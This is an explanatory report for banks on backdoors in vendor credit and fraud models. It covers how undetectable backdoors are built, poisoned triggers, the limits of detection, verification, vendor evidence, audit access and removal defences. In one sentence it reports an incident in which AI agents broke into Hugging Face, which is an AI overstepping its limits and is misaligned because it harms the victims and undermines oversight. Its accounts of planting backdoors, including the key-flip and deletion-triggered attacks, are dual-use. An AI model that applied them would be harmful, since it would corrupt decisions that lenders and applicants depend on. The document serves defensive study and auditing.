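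|P(tester answers "backdoor" when there is one) − P(tester answers "backdoor" when there is none)| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here n measures the level of security, much like the length of a password. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. The tester's running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of n, because without that limit the tester could try every possible key.

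In the game, everyone also knows what honest training looks like. A bank that lets the vendor choose the training method does not know this, so it is in a weaker position than the tester.

### When the tester has only scores

The score-only result relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. A company signs the update with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible.

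The backdoored model checks whether part of each application holds a valid signature of the rest. If it does, the model returns the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it returns the ordinary model's answer. A tester can see a difference from the ordinary model only by submitting a valid signature, so anyone who could find the backdoor with queries could also forge signatures.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the model's input has room for one. Secure signatures exist if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

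Under these assumptions, the result applies to every kind of model, including boosted trees. The review of surprising cases described earlier fails against this backdoor because each signature depends on the rest of the application, so two triggered applications need not share any values. Seeing many triggered applications also does not help anyone create another.

But a short loan form may not have enough room for a signature. Signatures from Ed25519, a common scheme, are 512 bits long. An accomplice who can freely choose the last three digits of the loan amount, the last three digits of income and one of 16 loan purposes has 16 million options, or about 24 bits. An attacker could use a shorter code, but a tester could then try all 16 million versions of one declined application in 27 minutes at 10,000 scores a second. The theorem is more worrying if the vendor's service also receives long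 free-text fields or uploaded documents.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who has the model file, and it would be hard to hide in a small tree model. Each branch of a tree compares one field with one number, whereas a signature check mixes hundreds of bits. A single tree needs about a million final groups just to work out whether an odd number of 20 yes-or-no fields are "yes". A reviewer would probably notice a tree that size, or a separate piece of code beside the trees. Access to the model file therefore helps a bank detect this attack, provided the bank also gets the scoring code.

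A bank that sees only a model's scores might look for delays caused by a backdoor's extra computation, but a hosted service can be slow for many unrelated reasons. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a signature backdoor for image classifiers that added considerable computing time, though the delay depends on the signature scheme.

### When the tester sees the weights

The stronger result covers a method called random Fourier features, which passes each record through many randomly chosen cosine waves:

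F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

- x is the record, written as a list of numbers.
- gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and bᵢ is a random shift.
- gᵢ · x multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results.
- wᵢ is a weight that training chooses. A positive total means "will repay".

The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers gᵢ. These numbers look normal, but for a secret key k, gᵢ · k is nearly always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application therefore shifts nearly every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign.

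Suppose the weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, and an applicant's cosines are −0.8, −0.2 and 0.1. The total is −0.40 + 0.06 + 0.04 = −0.30, so the model predicts default. Adding the key flips the sign of each cosine, so the total becomes +0.30 and the model predicts repayment.

Even a tester with all the weights and training data cannot feasibly tell these random numbers from honestly generated ones if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. Its difficulty rests on the same family of problems that quantum-resistant encryption relies on. The paper has a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

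Neither proof covers boosted trees. Training boosted trees uses randomness mainly to choose rows and fields, so the finished file has no large table of random numbers in which to hide a key. This gives reason to doubt that the trick carries over, but it doesn't prove that trees are safe. The IEEE Spectrum headline about backdoors in "any" machine-learning algorithm is therefore right only for testers who can't see inside the model.

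The random-features backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key k. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026) showed that ordinary scientific software is enough to build it, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models. They caution that the hardness proofs concern large inputs and may mean little at the sizes they tried, up to 128 numbers per record. They add that reusing a key could leave a pattern in a log of past inputs.

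### Wider and narrower results since 2022

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to neural networks trained by any method, as long as the vendor obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly understand it. An honest vendor might do this to protect its trade secrets. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, because they rely on an extreme form of obfuscation that is still impractical. Even so, access to an obfuscated model file may be little better for a bank than score-only access.

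*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers. Even unlimited computing power barely helps a tester detect the backdoor, but this guarantee is strong only when the network has far more inputs than first-layer outputs. That condition is hard to meet with a loan table of 30 fields. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very dissimilar records receive almost the same output.

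They also point out that, in the random-features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner less of an advantage than the original result suggests.

Two other papers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), describe attempts to hide backdoors in modern pre-trained networks. The attempts mainly target image classifiers, but a bank that uses a tabular foundation model should follow this work more closely than one that uses boosted trees.

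Testers do better if they only have to decide whether one particular input contains the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove that a very quick check works for a single decision tree. The check rejects an input if it ends up too deep in the tree. If a tree has 1,000 final groups and each yes-or-no field is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", at most 0.1% of random records can reach a group 20 or more questions deep. A backdoor that rarely affects random records has to use such a group, so a record that lands there is suspicious.

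Their proof requires records in which every combination of values is equally likely and an attack that works for a randomly chosen trigger. In real loan data, some combinations are more common than others, and a real attacker chooses the trigger. Boosted models also add up many shallow trees, often about six questions deep, so depth alone would reveal little. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient check of this kind exists for general computer programs, under assumptions similar to those of Kalavasis and colleagues.

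### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Poisoned training data raises a problem unrelated to cryptography. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without extra assumptions. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to label other pictures as cats when they added a hat. In another case, adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a model trained on unaltered data answer "tennis ball".

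The home-repair trigger has the same problem. Suppose a city once guaranteed loans of exactly 10,000 over 48 months for home repairs, and all 50 borrowers repaid. The training table could be identical to one in which an attacker had altered 50 loans. An analyst would have to check the loan contracts to tell the two cases apart.

Every test for poisoned records therefore depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Khaddaj and colleagues give several examples:

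| What the test assumes | How an attacker can break it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned records form a separate group inside the network, as in Spectral Signatures | Design them to resemble clean records inside the network |
| The trigger is a small change, as in Neural Cleanse | Use a larger change that looks natural, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records don't help the model with clean ones | Use records with correct labels |

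They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data among those that occur in the same number of records. A feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the model's average output on records with the feature when the training data contain k such records. A successful attack must raise this output substantially with few records, so the trigger's strength has to be high at some value of k. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that instead.

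They tested this idea on eight attacks on small images. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data to estimate how much each training image affected the models' answers on other images. Before the defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. Removing the most suspicious images, usually a tenth of the data, and retraining raised this to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by one to three percentage points.

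The assumption failed at first in one test with 5% of the images poisoned, because each random half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. Samples of 30% of the data solved the problem, but the researchers could see this only because they knew which images they had poisoned, which a bank would not know. Computing time might be less of an obstacle, because 100,000 boosted-tree models at ten seconds each would take one computer about 12 days.

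A test that made no assumptions would need an unrealistic amount of data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves that the required number of training records grows with the number of possible records, and concludes that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tables. A table with 30 fields and 20 values in each has about 10³⁹ possible records.

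### What a bank can prove about a simple model

A traditional scorecard gives points for each answer and adds them up. With eight fields and five possible answers in each, there are 390,625 different applications, and a computer can score them all in 39 seconds. With 15 fields and six answers in each, there are 470 billion, which would take a year and a half. The bank can check the scorecard's 90 point values instead, because they describe the whole model.

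In such a scorecard, the effect of a combination of answers is just the sum of each answer's effect. Suppose an attacker wants a particular amount, purpose and term to lower an applicant's risk total by 2.5 when they appear together. If each answer contributes equally, everyone who wants a home-repair loan gets a reduction of about 0.83 for that answer, whatever the amount and term. The bank would see an implausible number in the table, and probably too many defaults on home-repair loans.

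A monotone model is less restrictive. Its score can move in only one direction as a particular field rises, so a larger loan, for example, can never lower the predicted risk. XGBoost can enforce this during training. A bank with access to the model file can confirm it by checking that no tree's output falls as the loan amount rises. The model's score is based on the sum of the trees' outputs, so if none of them falls, the sum can't fall either.

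The edited model described earlier would fail this check. Its second tree adds −0.2 for a 48-month home-repair loan of 10,369 and −2.5 for one of 10,370. To comply, the attacker would have to give every smaller home-repair loan of that length the same −2.5, leaving many affected loans for ordinary tests to find. The restriction does not help with fields that have no natural order, such as purpose. It also permits triggers at the favourable end of a scale, such as an implausibly high income.

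Another kind of proof limits the effect of poisoned records. Khaddaj and colleagues describe methods that train separate models on separate parts of the data. Suppose a bank divides 5,000 loans at random among 101 models and takes a majority vote. If 80 models vote to decline an applicant, 29 altered loans can't reverse the result, because each affects only one model, so at least 51 votes to decline would remain. The 50 altered loans in the home-repair attack could reverse it. Each model would also learn from only about 50 loans, so its predictions would be poor.

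### Checking a boosted model against a stated property

Formal verification uses a program to prove that a model has a stated property for every possible input, or to find an input that violates the property. It can work on boosted trees because their thresholds divide all possible applications into a finite number of regions, and all applications in the same region get the same score.

One useful property to prove is that changing only the loan's purpose and term never moves an applicant's total, before the logistic function, by more than 1.0. In the original two-tree model, the largest possible change is 0.6, from +0.4 to −0.2, so the proof succeeds. In the edited model, switching from a 60-month car loan to a 48-month home-repair loan can lower the total by 2.9, from +0.4 to −2.5, for an applicant who asks for 10,370. The program would report this pair of applications. It would find the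 rule even if no real application had ever matched it.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many regions of possible inputs contain a pair that breaks the limit, with a guaranteed margin of error. Earlier programs looked for one such pair. Naik, Garg and colleagues tested their program on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees, each three to six levels deep. A vendor's model with 500 trees would be well beyond that range. The estimate also doesn't measure how many people could be affected, since many regions may contain no plausible applicant.

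These checks are hard in the worst case, like the search for planted rules. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes an early method that often needed more than ten minutes for 100 trees of up to ten levels. Quick approximations can help, but their estimates may be too loose to prove anything. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), one approximation confirmed within a fraction of a second that random forests' outputs stayed in a plausible range, but its estimates were too loose for boosted models.

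Checking how far one application can change before the decision flips is easier than proving that a model has no backdoor. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives useful guarantees of this kind for boosted models with hundreds of deep trees. A bank could run such a check on a few hundred declined applicants. This could show that small changes to their applications wouldn't get them approved, but it wouldn't cover other applicants or larger changes.

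The property about purpose and term leaves a good deal unproven too:

- **Other fields.** A trigger could use the amount and the income instead. The bank can't simply apply the same limit to every pair of fields, because a higher income and a smaller loan should move the score a long way.
- **Smaller changes.** If the bank declines anyone above 20%, a reduction of 1.0 could still get an applicant with a default probability of 40% approved.
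- **Everything outside the trees.** The proof does not cover an extra rule in the scoring code, and it is worthless if the vendor runs a different file.

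## What documents and access should a bank demand from the vendor?

A bank should demand enough evidence to check that the training records are genuine, that training on them produced the model it approved, and that the vendor still runs that model. Most vendor documents help with only one of these checks, and many contain statements that the bank can't verify.

### What each document can rule out

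Several of the documents below rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash.

| Document | Route it helps to close | What the bank can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data sources and record counts | Poisoned records from a broker or other supplier | Counts against the training table; a sample against loan contracts | That the vendor trained on this table |
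| Labelling history | An insider who changes outcomes | Changed labels against payment records | That nobody edited the history |
| Code and build logs | A compromised pipeline; an extra rule in the scoring code | The code itself, and whether it rebuilds the model | That the live service runs the same code |
| Component list | A corrupted library or pre-trained network | Hashes of public components | That the list is complete |
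| Signed model file with its hash | A replaced file | The signature and hash, each time it loads the file | That the file was clean when the vendor signed it |
| Test reports | None on their own | The results, by repeating the tests on its own loans | Everything it doesn't repeat |
| Change log | A backdoored update | The log against its own record of hashes and scores | That nothing changed between checks |
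| Security attestation | Anyone who gains write access | The scope, dates and exceptions | The attesting auditor's work |

Record counts have to be exact because one of the health-insurance attacks needed only a single false record, and rounding to the nearest hundred would hide it.

A labelling history can show more than the finished table. In the home-repair example, it would show about ten labels changing from "defaulted" to "repaid", perhaps from one employee's account on one evening. Some changes like this are honest corrections made after a late payment, but those should match a payment in the ledger. An insider who controls the table may also control its history, so the history is more reliable if a separate team keeps it and nobody can overwrite old entries.

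If a vendor writes "we screen our training data for poisoning", the bank has only an assurance. If the vendor also supplies the screening program, the flagged records and the hash of the training table, the bank can ask a reviewer with access to the table to repeat the screen. A security attestation is stronger evidence than an assurance but weaker than a screen the reviewer can repeat. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an outside accountant examines a service firm's controls. The report may show that few people could edit the training data, but the accountant doesn't check whether those people edited it honestly.

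### Component lists and signed files

Software firms often supply a "bill of materials", which lists the components in a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, covers software in general. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of additional elements for AI systems. The list includes the model's hash and its lineage (any earlier model it came from). For each dataset, the group suggests a hash, the source, the collection method, the labelling steps and summary statistics. A vendor that builds on a public tabular foundation model would therefore name that model, and the bank could check the foundation model's hash.

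The G7 list is voluntary. It doesn't specifically include the number of records from each source or changes to individual labels, so a bank should add both. The group warns that such a list isn't enough on its own and needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools mainly detect publicly known flaws, which won't include a backdoor planted in one vendor's credit model.

A signature protects the model file after the vendor has finished it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

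1. The vendor's program calculates a hash for every file in the package and signs the list of hashes with a secret key.
2. The bank checks the signature with the matching public key, which it should obtain separately from the files.
3. The bank recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list.

If the files match the vendor's signature, nobody has changed them since the vendor signed them, but an insider could have changed them earlier. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends one signed statement at the end of training and another at publication. If the hashes in the two statements differ, somebody altered the file in between. The paper also recommends checking the signature after downloading the model and again immediately before loading it.

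Vendors can sign other claims too, such as which dataset they used or what score the model got in a test. The signature shows who made the claim, but the claim can still be false. A signature is mainly useful to a bank in a later dispute, because the vendor can't easily deny having made the claim.

NVIDIA has signed every model in its public NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the coalition, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the format. Signing helps a bank that downloads a public network, but these examples are weak evidence about whether sellers of credit scores sign their models.

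Signatures are much less useful when the vendor hosts the model. In a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that signing model files covers neither the origin of the training data nor the outputs of a running service. Sharif also claims that no production system signs each output to tie it to a model version and its training data. Sharif has a reason to stress this gap because the draft proposes such a system, but a bank that receives only scores does face it.

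### Rebuilding the model

Training is reproducible if the same data, code and settings always give the same model file. For boosted trees, the vendor must record the exact training table, the version of every library, the settings and the seed, which is the number that fixes the program's random choices of rows and fields.

Two runs can still differ because computers round decimals. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If several processors add up the loan data in a different order, a tiny difference like this can change which of two almost equally good splits the algorithm picks, and all the later trees may change. Using the same hardware and a single processor usually solves the problem for boosted trees, but large neural networks are harder to reproduce.

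A bank with development access can rebuild the model itself. Otherwise it could use an escrow agent, a neutral firm that holds the vendor's material under a contract with both sides:

1. The vendor deposits the training table, code and settings with the agent and gives the bank their hashes.
2. The bank chooses the seed, and the vendor trains the model with it.
3. The agent repeats the training and sends the bank the hash of the result.
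4. The bank compares this hash with that of the file it received.

The bank should choose the seed because a dishonest vendor could otherwise pick random numbers that plant a backdoor, as in the random-features attack. The agent should also download public libraries from their original source, since the vendor could have altered its copies.

This procedure would expose the edited tree described earlier, because the rebuilt file would have a different hash. It would not expose the 50 altered loans, because the agent would train on the same poisoned table, get the same backdoor and report a match. A hidden rule in the deposited code would also go undetected unless somebody read the code. A successful rebuild is therefore strong evidence that nobody changed the file after training, but it doesn't show that the data are clean.

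For a hosted model, the agent can send 10,000 applications to both the rebuilt model and the live service and compare the scores. Different scores would show that the vendor runs something else. Even if the scores match, the live service could still contain a rule that none of those applications triggers.

### Why vendors refuse

Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor with the model file could copy the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even someone who can only query a model may be able to extract training data or build an imitation. A vendor may also have trained on loans from several competing lenders, and privacy law or its contracts may forbid it from showing one lender's customer data to another. Criminals who learned a fraud model's thresholds could keep each payment just below them.

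These reasons justify limiting copying and who sees the material, but not refusing all outside access. The vendor's own staff already know the thresholds. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI developers regularly recruit from each other. The paper suggests several arrangements that would also suit a credit model.

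The bank's validator could work in a secure room at the vendor's office and leave with only the results. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. The vendor could also let the bank run any test it likes on the real model in a closed environment that prevents copying. Or the vendor could give the bank a mock model and mock data to write tests with, then run those tests on the real model and data. The bank would then need proof that the vendor used the right file, such as a signed record of its hash, and that nobody altered the results.

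Banks that use the same product could also share an independent validator. If a full review cost 300,000, ten banks would pay 30,000 each. A shared validator could also ask every lender in the pooled data to check a sample of its own loans, which no single bank can do. But all ten banks would share the validator's blind spots. The banks, not the vendor, should choose the validator. The Federal Reserve expects a bank that uses outside help to oversee the work and integrate it into its own risk management, so filing the validator's certificate isn't enough.

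The terms of such a review can limit what it tests. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation that followed the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A bank that accepted similar terms from a credit-model vendor could not run most of the tests in the table below.

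### How much can an auditor learn from scores alone?

Many banks will have to manage with scores alone, though the US guidance gives no figures on how often vendors withhold the rest.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider query access the minimum for any audit, mainly because query answers come from the system itself and are more conclusive than documents. Casper and colleagues consider query access too weak for a rigorous audit and cite research in which query-based tests were unreliable at finding backdoors. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. That objection also weakens Cen and Alur's argument when the vendor, or someone who works there, is suspected of planting the backdoor.

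A recent experiment seems to favour query access. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. The language model GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, though it could only submit patient records and read predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws.

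These flaws were much easier to find than a backdoor because each changed the predictions for at least 1% of patients, usually by a large amount, and the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for. The auditor raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test, and 21 of 24 audits of unaltered models listed at least one problem. A bank could use this method as a cheap first screen for broad errors, but a vendor should not cite it as proof that scores alone are enough to find a rare trigger.

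Goyal and colleagues tested a case closer to sabotage, in which a developer sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different, similar input. They simulated this with 1,500 small neural networks. With only yes-or-no answers, a detector had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it used. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

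This is a reason for a bank to insist on the exact default probability and not just "approve" or "decline". In the same study, more queries could largely replace deeper access when the task was to measure unfairness between groups, but not when it was to detect false answers. A bank worried about a dishonest scoring service should therefore not give up its request for the model file in return for free queries. Boosted trees have no hidden layers, but the vendor could return the final group that each application reached in every tree. This should make a false answer harder to invent, though Goyal and colleagues did not test it.

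### Terms for the contract

The bank has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should settle access for the whole life of the model.

The contract should require the vendor to notify the bank of any change to the model file, scoring code, data preparation, training data or example table, even if accuracy stays the same. Thirty days' notice would be reasonable for a credit model. A fraud vendor may need to respond to a new scam within hours, in which case it could notify the bank immediately and keep the old version ready.

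The bank should demand the right to retest the model when the vendor updates it. The vendor should run the old and new versions side by side so that the bank can score the same applications with both. The bank should also check whether the licence bans reverse engineering or bulk queries, because a systematic search for triggers could breach those terms.

The bank should ask the vendor to report any unauthorised access to training data, code or model files, including at its subcontractors. A standard data-breach clause may cover only the loss of personal data, so it might not apply to an intruder who changes 50 labels and steals nothing. The bank should also require the vendor to keep old model versions and logs for as long as the loans run, since a suspicious default may come long after the vendor would normally have deleted them.

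The bank needs the right to suspend the model without penalty while it investigates an unexplained result, because it may never be able to prove that there is a backdoor. It should also be able to keep its past scores and obtain the materials held in escrow if the vendor fails or withdraws the product.

A small bank is unlikely to get all of this. If the model consists of boosted trees, the bank should prioritize the model file and notice of changes, because together they let it inspect every rule and repeat the inspection after an update.

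### Which tests each level of access permits

Casper and colleagues match audit techniques to levels of access for AI systems in general. The table below shows the level of access needed for each test of credit and fraud models. A secure room or closed environment can count as model-file or development access if the validator can run the tests there and confirm the file's hash.

| Test | Score-only access | Model-file access | Development access |
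|---|---|---|---|
| Back-tests, fairness tests, comparison with a challenger model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing one field at a time | Yes, if the vendor allows enough queries | Yes | Yes |
| Searching all combinations of three fields | Usually too slow or expensive | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting a changed model | Partly, by resubmitting old applications | Yes, by comparing hashes | Yes |
| Testing every path in boosted trees | No | Yes | Yes |
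| Proving a limit on the effect of chosen fields | No | Yes, for smaller models | Yes, for smaller models |
| Comparing a network's weights with the public original | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the scoring code around the model | No | Only if the vendor includes it | Yes |
| Checking training records against loan contracts | No | No | Yes, if the lenders cooperate |
| Spectral Signatures | No | No | Yes for neural networks; untested for boosted trees |
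| Rebuilding the model | No | No | Yes, if training is reproducible |

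## What protects a bank when the tests find nothing?

A bank can still limit the damage from an undetected backdoor by changing the model, which may stop the trigger from working, or by restricting how much it can lose on a wrong approval. The evidence for changing the model comes from neural networks and is mixed. The case for restricting losses rests mostly on arithmetic, because there seem to be no published experiments on banks' own controls. But those controls work with any kind of model, and most of them need only its scores.

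Interest in such measures has grown as backdoors have become harder to detect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* recommends that future work prioritise defences that neutralise a backdoor without first identifying it.

### Retraining

Retraining on the same tainted table is unlikely to help. The program minimises the same total error, so the best-fitting model still rates the home-repair combination as low risk.

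Adding clean loans helps only slowly. In the earlier example, 55 of the 5,000 loans had the combination and one of those had defaulted, so the best-fitting default probability was about 1.8%. Another 5,000 clean loans would add about five with the combination, of which one might default. That makes two defaults in 60, or 3.3%, still far below the bank's 20% cut-off. Dropping old loans works better because it eventually removes the altered records.

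The accomplices' defaults may also undo the backdoor when the vendor retrains the model. If 40 accomplices use the trigger and never repay, and the vendor adds their loans to the original table, it will contain 95 loans with the combination, of which 41 defaulted. A model retrained on that table would give the combination a default probability of about 43%. Retraining may not fix a fraud model, because a triggered claim that nobody investigates enters the next training table as "legitimate" and strengthens the backdoor.

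The main experiment on retraining is the drift test described earlier. In it, Tajalli and colleagues found that retraining cut the attack success rate on the census data to 19% for TabNet but left it at 99% for SAINT. To simulate drift, they altered some columns, replacing categories with the rarest value and making numbers higher and more spread out. If incomes have a standard deviation of 15,000, a typical change would turn 31,000 into 40,800. After retraining, both models classified about 85% of clean records correctly, so a bank could not tell from accuracy which one still had a working backdoor.

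The poisoned records must have stayed in the training data, since SAINT could not otherwise have relearned the trigger. TabNet's backdoor may have failed because the drift blurred the trigger, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of drift and retraining. A bank can't choose how its applicants change, so it shouldn't count on TabNet's result.

Clean training data isn't enough to protect a bank if the attacker controls the training software. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that a poisoned build system can silently reinsert a backdoor after someone removes it. The bank or an escrow agent would therefore need to retrain the model on a separate system with fresh copies of the libraries.

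Deleting training records can activate a backdoor. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which someone plants a weak trigger and later strengthens it by asking the model's owner to remove chosen records. Suppose an attacker plants 100 home-repair loans containing the trigger, 50 marked "repaid" and 50 marked "defaulted". The model gives loans with the trigger a default risk of about 49%, and any test of the trigger fails to detect the backdoor. If the vendor then deletes the 50 defaulted loans and retrains the model, the risk falls to about 2%. A vendor should therefore treat a batch of deletions as a material change to the model.

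### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning is meant to repair a neural network using records that the bank trusts. The defender first runs clean records through the network and removes the neurons that respond least, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. The removal usually lowers ordinary accuracy too, so the defender then trains the remaining network further on clean records.

Pleiter and colleagues tried this on an FT-Transformer trained on the forest data, with a trigger in one field. The table shows the results in percent.

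| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 95.4 | 99.7 |
| After pruning | 70.2 | 1.7 |
| After further training on 20,000 clean records | 92.1 | 4.2 |

The repair lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, which a bank might accept. But the researchers had to remove half of the neurons in the layers they pruned, and accuracy began to fall well before the attack success rate did. This suggests the same neurons handled both the trigger and ordinary records. The researchers knew when to stop because they could measure the attack success rate. A bank that doesn't know the trigger would see only the model's accuracy falling and would probably stop too early.

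Tajalli and colleagues tested fine-pruning against the CatBack attack, removing up to 90% of the neurons in the chosen layers. Before fine-pruning, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time in every case below.

| Data | FT-Transformer: clean accuracy before and after | Attack success after | SAINT: clean accuracy before and after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 99.95, 99.95 | 0.15 | 99.94, 99.95 | 91.5 |
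| Census | 86.4, 85.3 | 25.4 | 85.7, 87.9 | 84.3 |
| Bank marketing | 86.4, 80.9 | 23.3 | 85.9, 86.9 | 99.96 |
| Forest plots | 96.3, 79.3 | 98.7 | 96.7, 90.6 | 65.5 |
| Particle collisions | 84.0, 77.2 | 64.0 | 80.6, 78.9 | 77.7 |

On the card data, fine-pruning removed the backdoor from the FT-Transformer but left it almost intact in the other network. Accuracy was the same for both, so a bank could not have told from it which repair had worked. The trigger in this test made the networks label transactions as fraud, so the success on the FT-Transformer doesn't show that fine-pruning would stop a criminal whose trigger makes fraud look legitimate.

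The forest results are the most discouraging. Pleiter's team had cut the backdoor's success rate to 4.2% on the same data with the same kind of network, but against CatBack, pruning and retraining left it at 98.7% and lowered accuracy by 17 points. This may be because CatBack's trigger can use many fields instead of one, though the two teams also pruned and retrained differently.

Results on images are similar. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) reports a 32% attack success rate after fine-pruning in one test. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the rate fell clearly only when pruning also badly damaged accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that training the network further on inputs altered to fool it can help erase triggers, but this evidence also comes from images.

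Fine-pruning can't be applied directly to boosted trees, because they have no neurons to rank and no weights that further training can adjust gradually. The nearest equivalent is to cut branches that clean records rarely reach. Pruning can leave most planted rules working, as Huang and colleagues found with random forests. It may also cut branches that matter for unusual but honest applicants.

A bank with the model file could instead keep the trees' splits and recalculate the leaf values from its own loans. XGBoost has a setting for this. In the edited model described earlier, no real loan reaches the leaf for home-repair loans of exactly 10,370, so XGBoost could replace that leaf's value of −2.5 with zero. There seem to be no published tests of this as a defence, and it would fail if the bank's own loans included the poisoned ones.

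### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove an undetectable backdoor. Two of the four researchers had helped prove in 2022 that such backdoors exist. The four compare their method to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. To add 7 and 5, a user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is −33 and wraps around to 67. The user then asks for 45 + 67 and gets 12. The program never receives the original question. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

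The same trick works on a credit model if risk is close to a linear function of the fields. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 and wants 10,000, and the model gives a suspiciously low risk total of −3.1. The bank ignores that answer and asks about two random applications that lie on a straight line with this one:

| Income | Amount | Risk total |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 14,000 | −1.0 |
| 40,000 | 12,000 | −0.8 |
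| 30,000 | 10,000 | −0.6, by extending the line |

The bank repeats this with other lines and takes the median. An attacker can corrupt the answer for the chosen applicant, but not for most random applications, because the model would then be visibly inaccurate. Averaging the model's answers for near-copies of the application would be less safe, since an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the near-copies. For example, small changes to the income on a home-repair loan application with the trigger would leave the trigger in place.

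Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three classes of problem:

- **Outcomes close to a linear function.** The method needs only scores, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of fields.
- **Outcomes close to a polynomial**, which can include products of fields. The bank needs more points on each line, and errors grow much faster.
- **"Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no fields.** These are rules that consist of a limited number of patterns, each with a substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and rules that use only a few fields. The defender queries the model to find which patterns matter, estimates their weights from honestly labelled records, and builds a new model from them.

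In each case, the guarantee is that the corrected answers will be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

Real credit data don't meet the conditions of these proofs. The proofs require uniformly distributed inputs, so an income of 18,000 must be as common with a loan of 200,000 as with one of 5,000. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. With 30 fields, guaranteeing a risk total to within 0.6 requires the model to be accurate to within 0.001 on most applications. For a tree of up to three questions on eight yes-or-no fields, the model can be wrong on only about 0.04% of records, while loan models are often wrong on a third.

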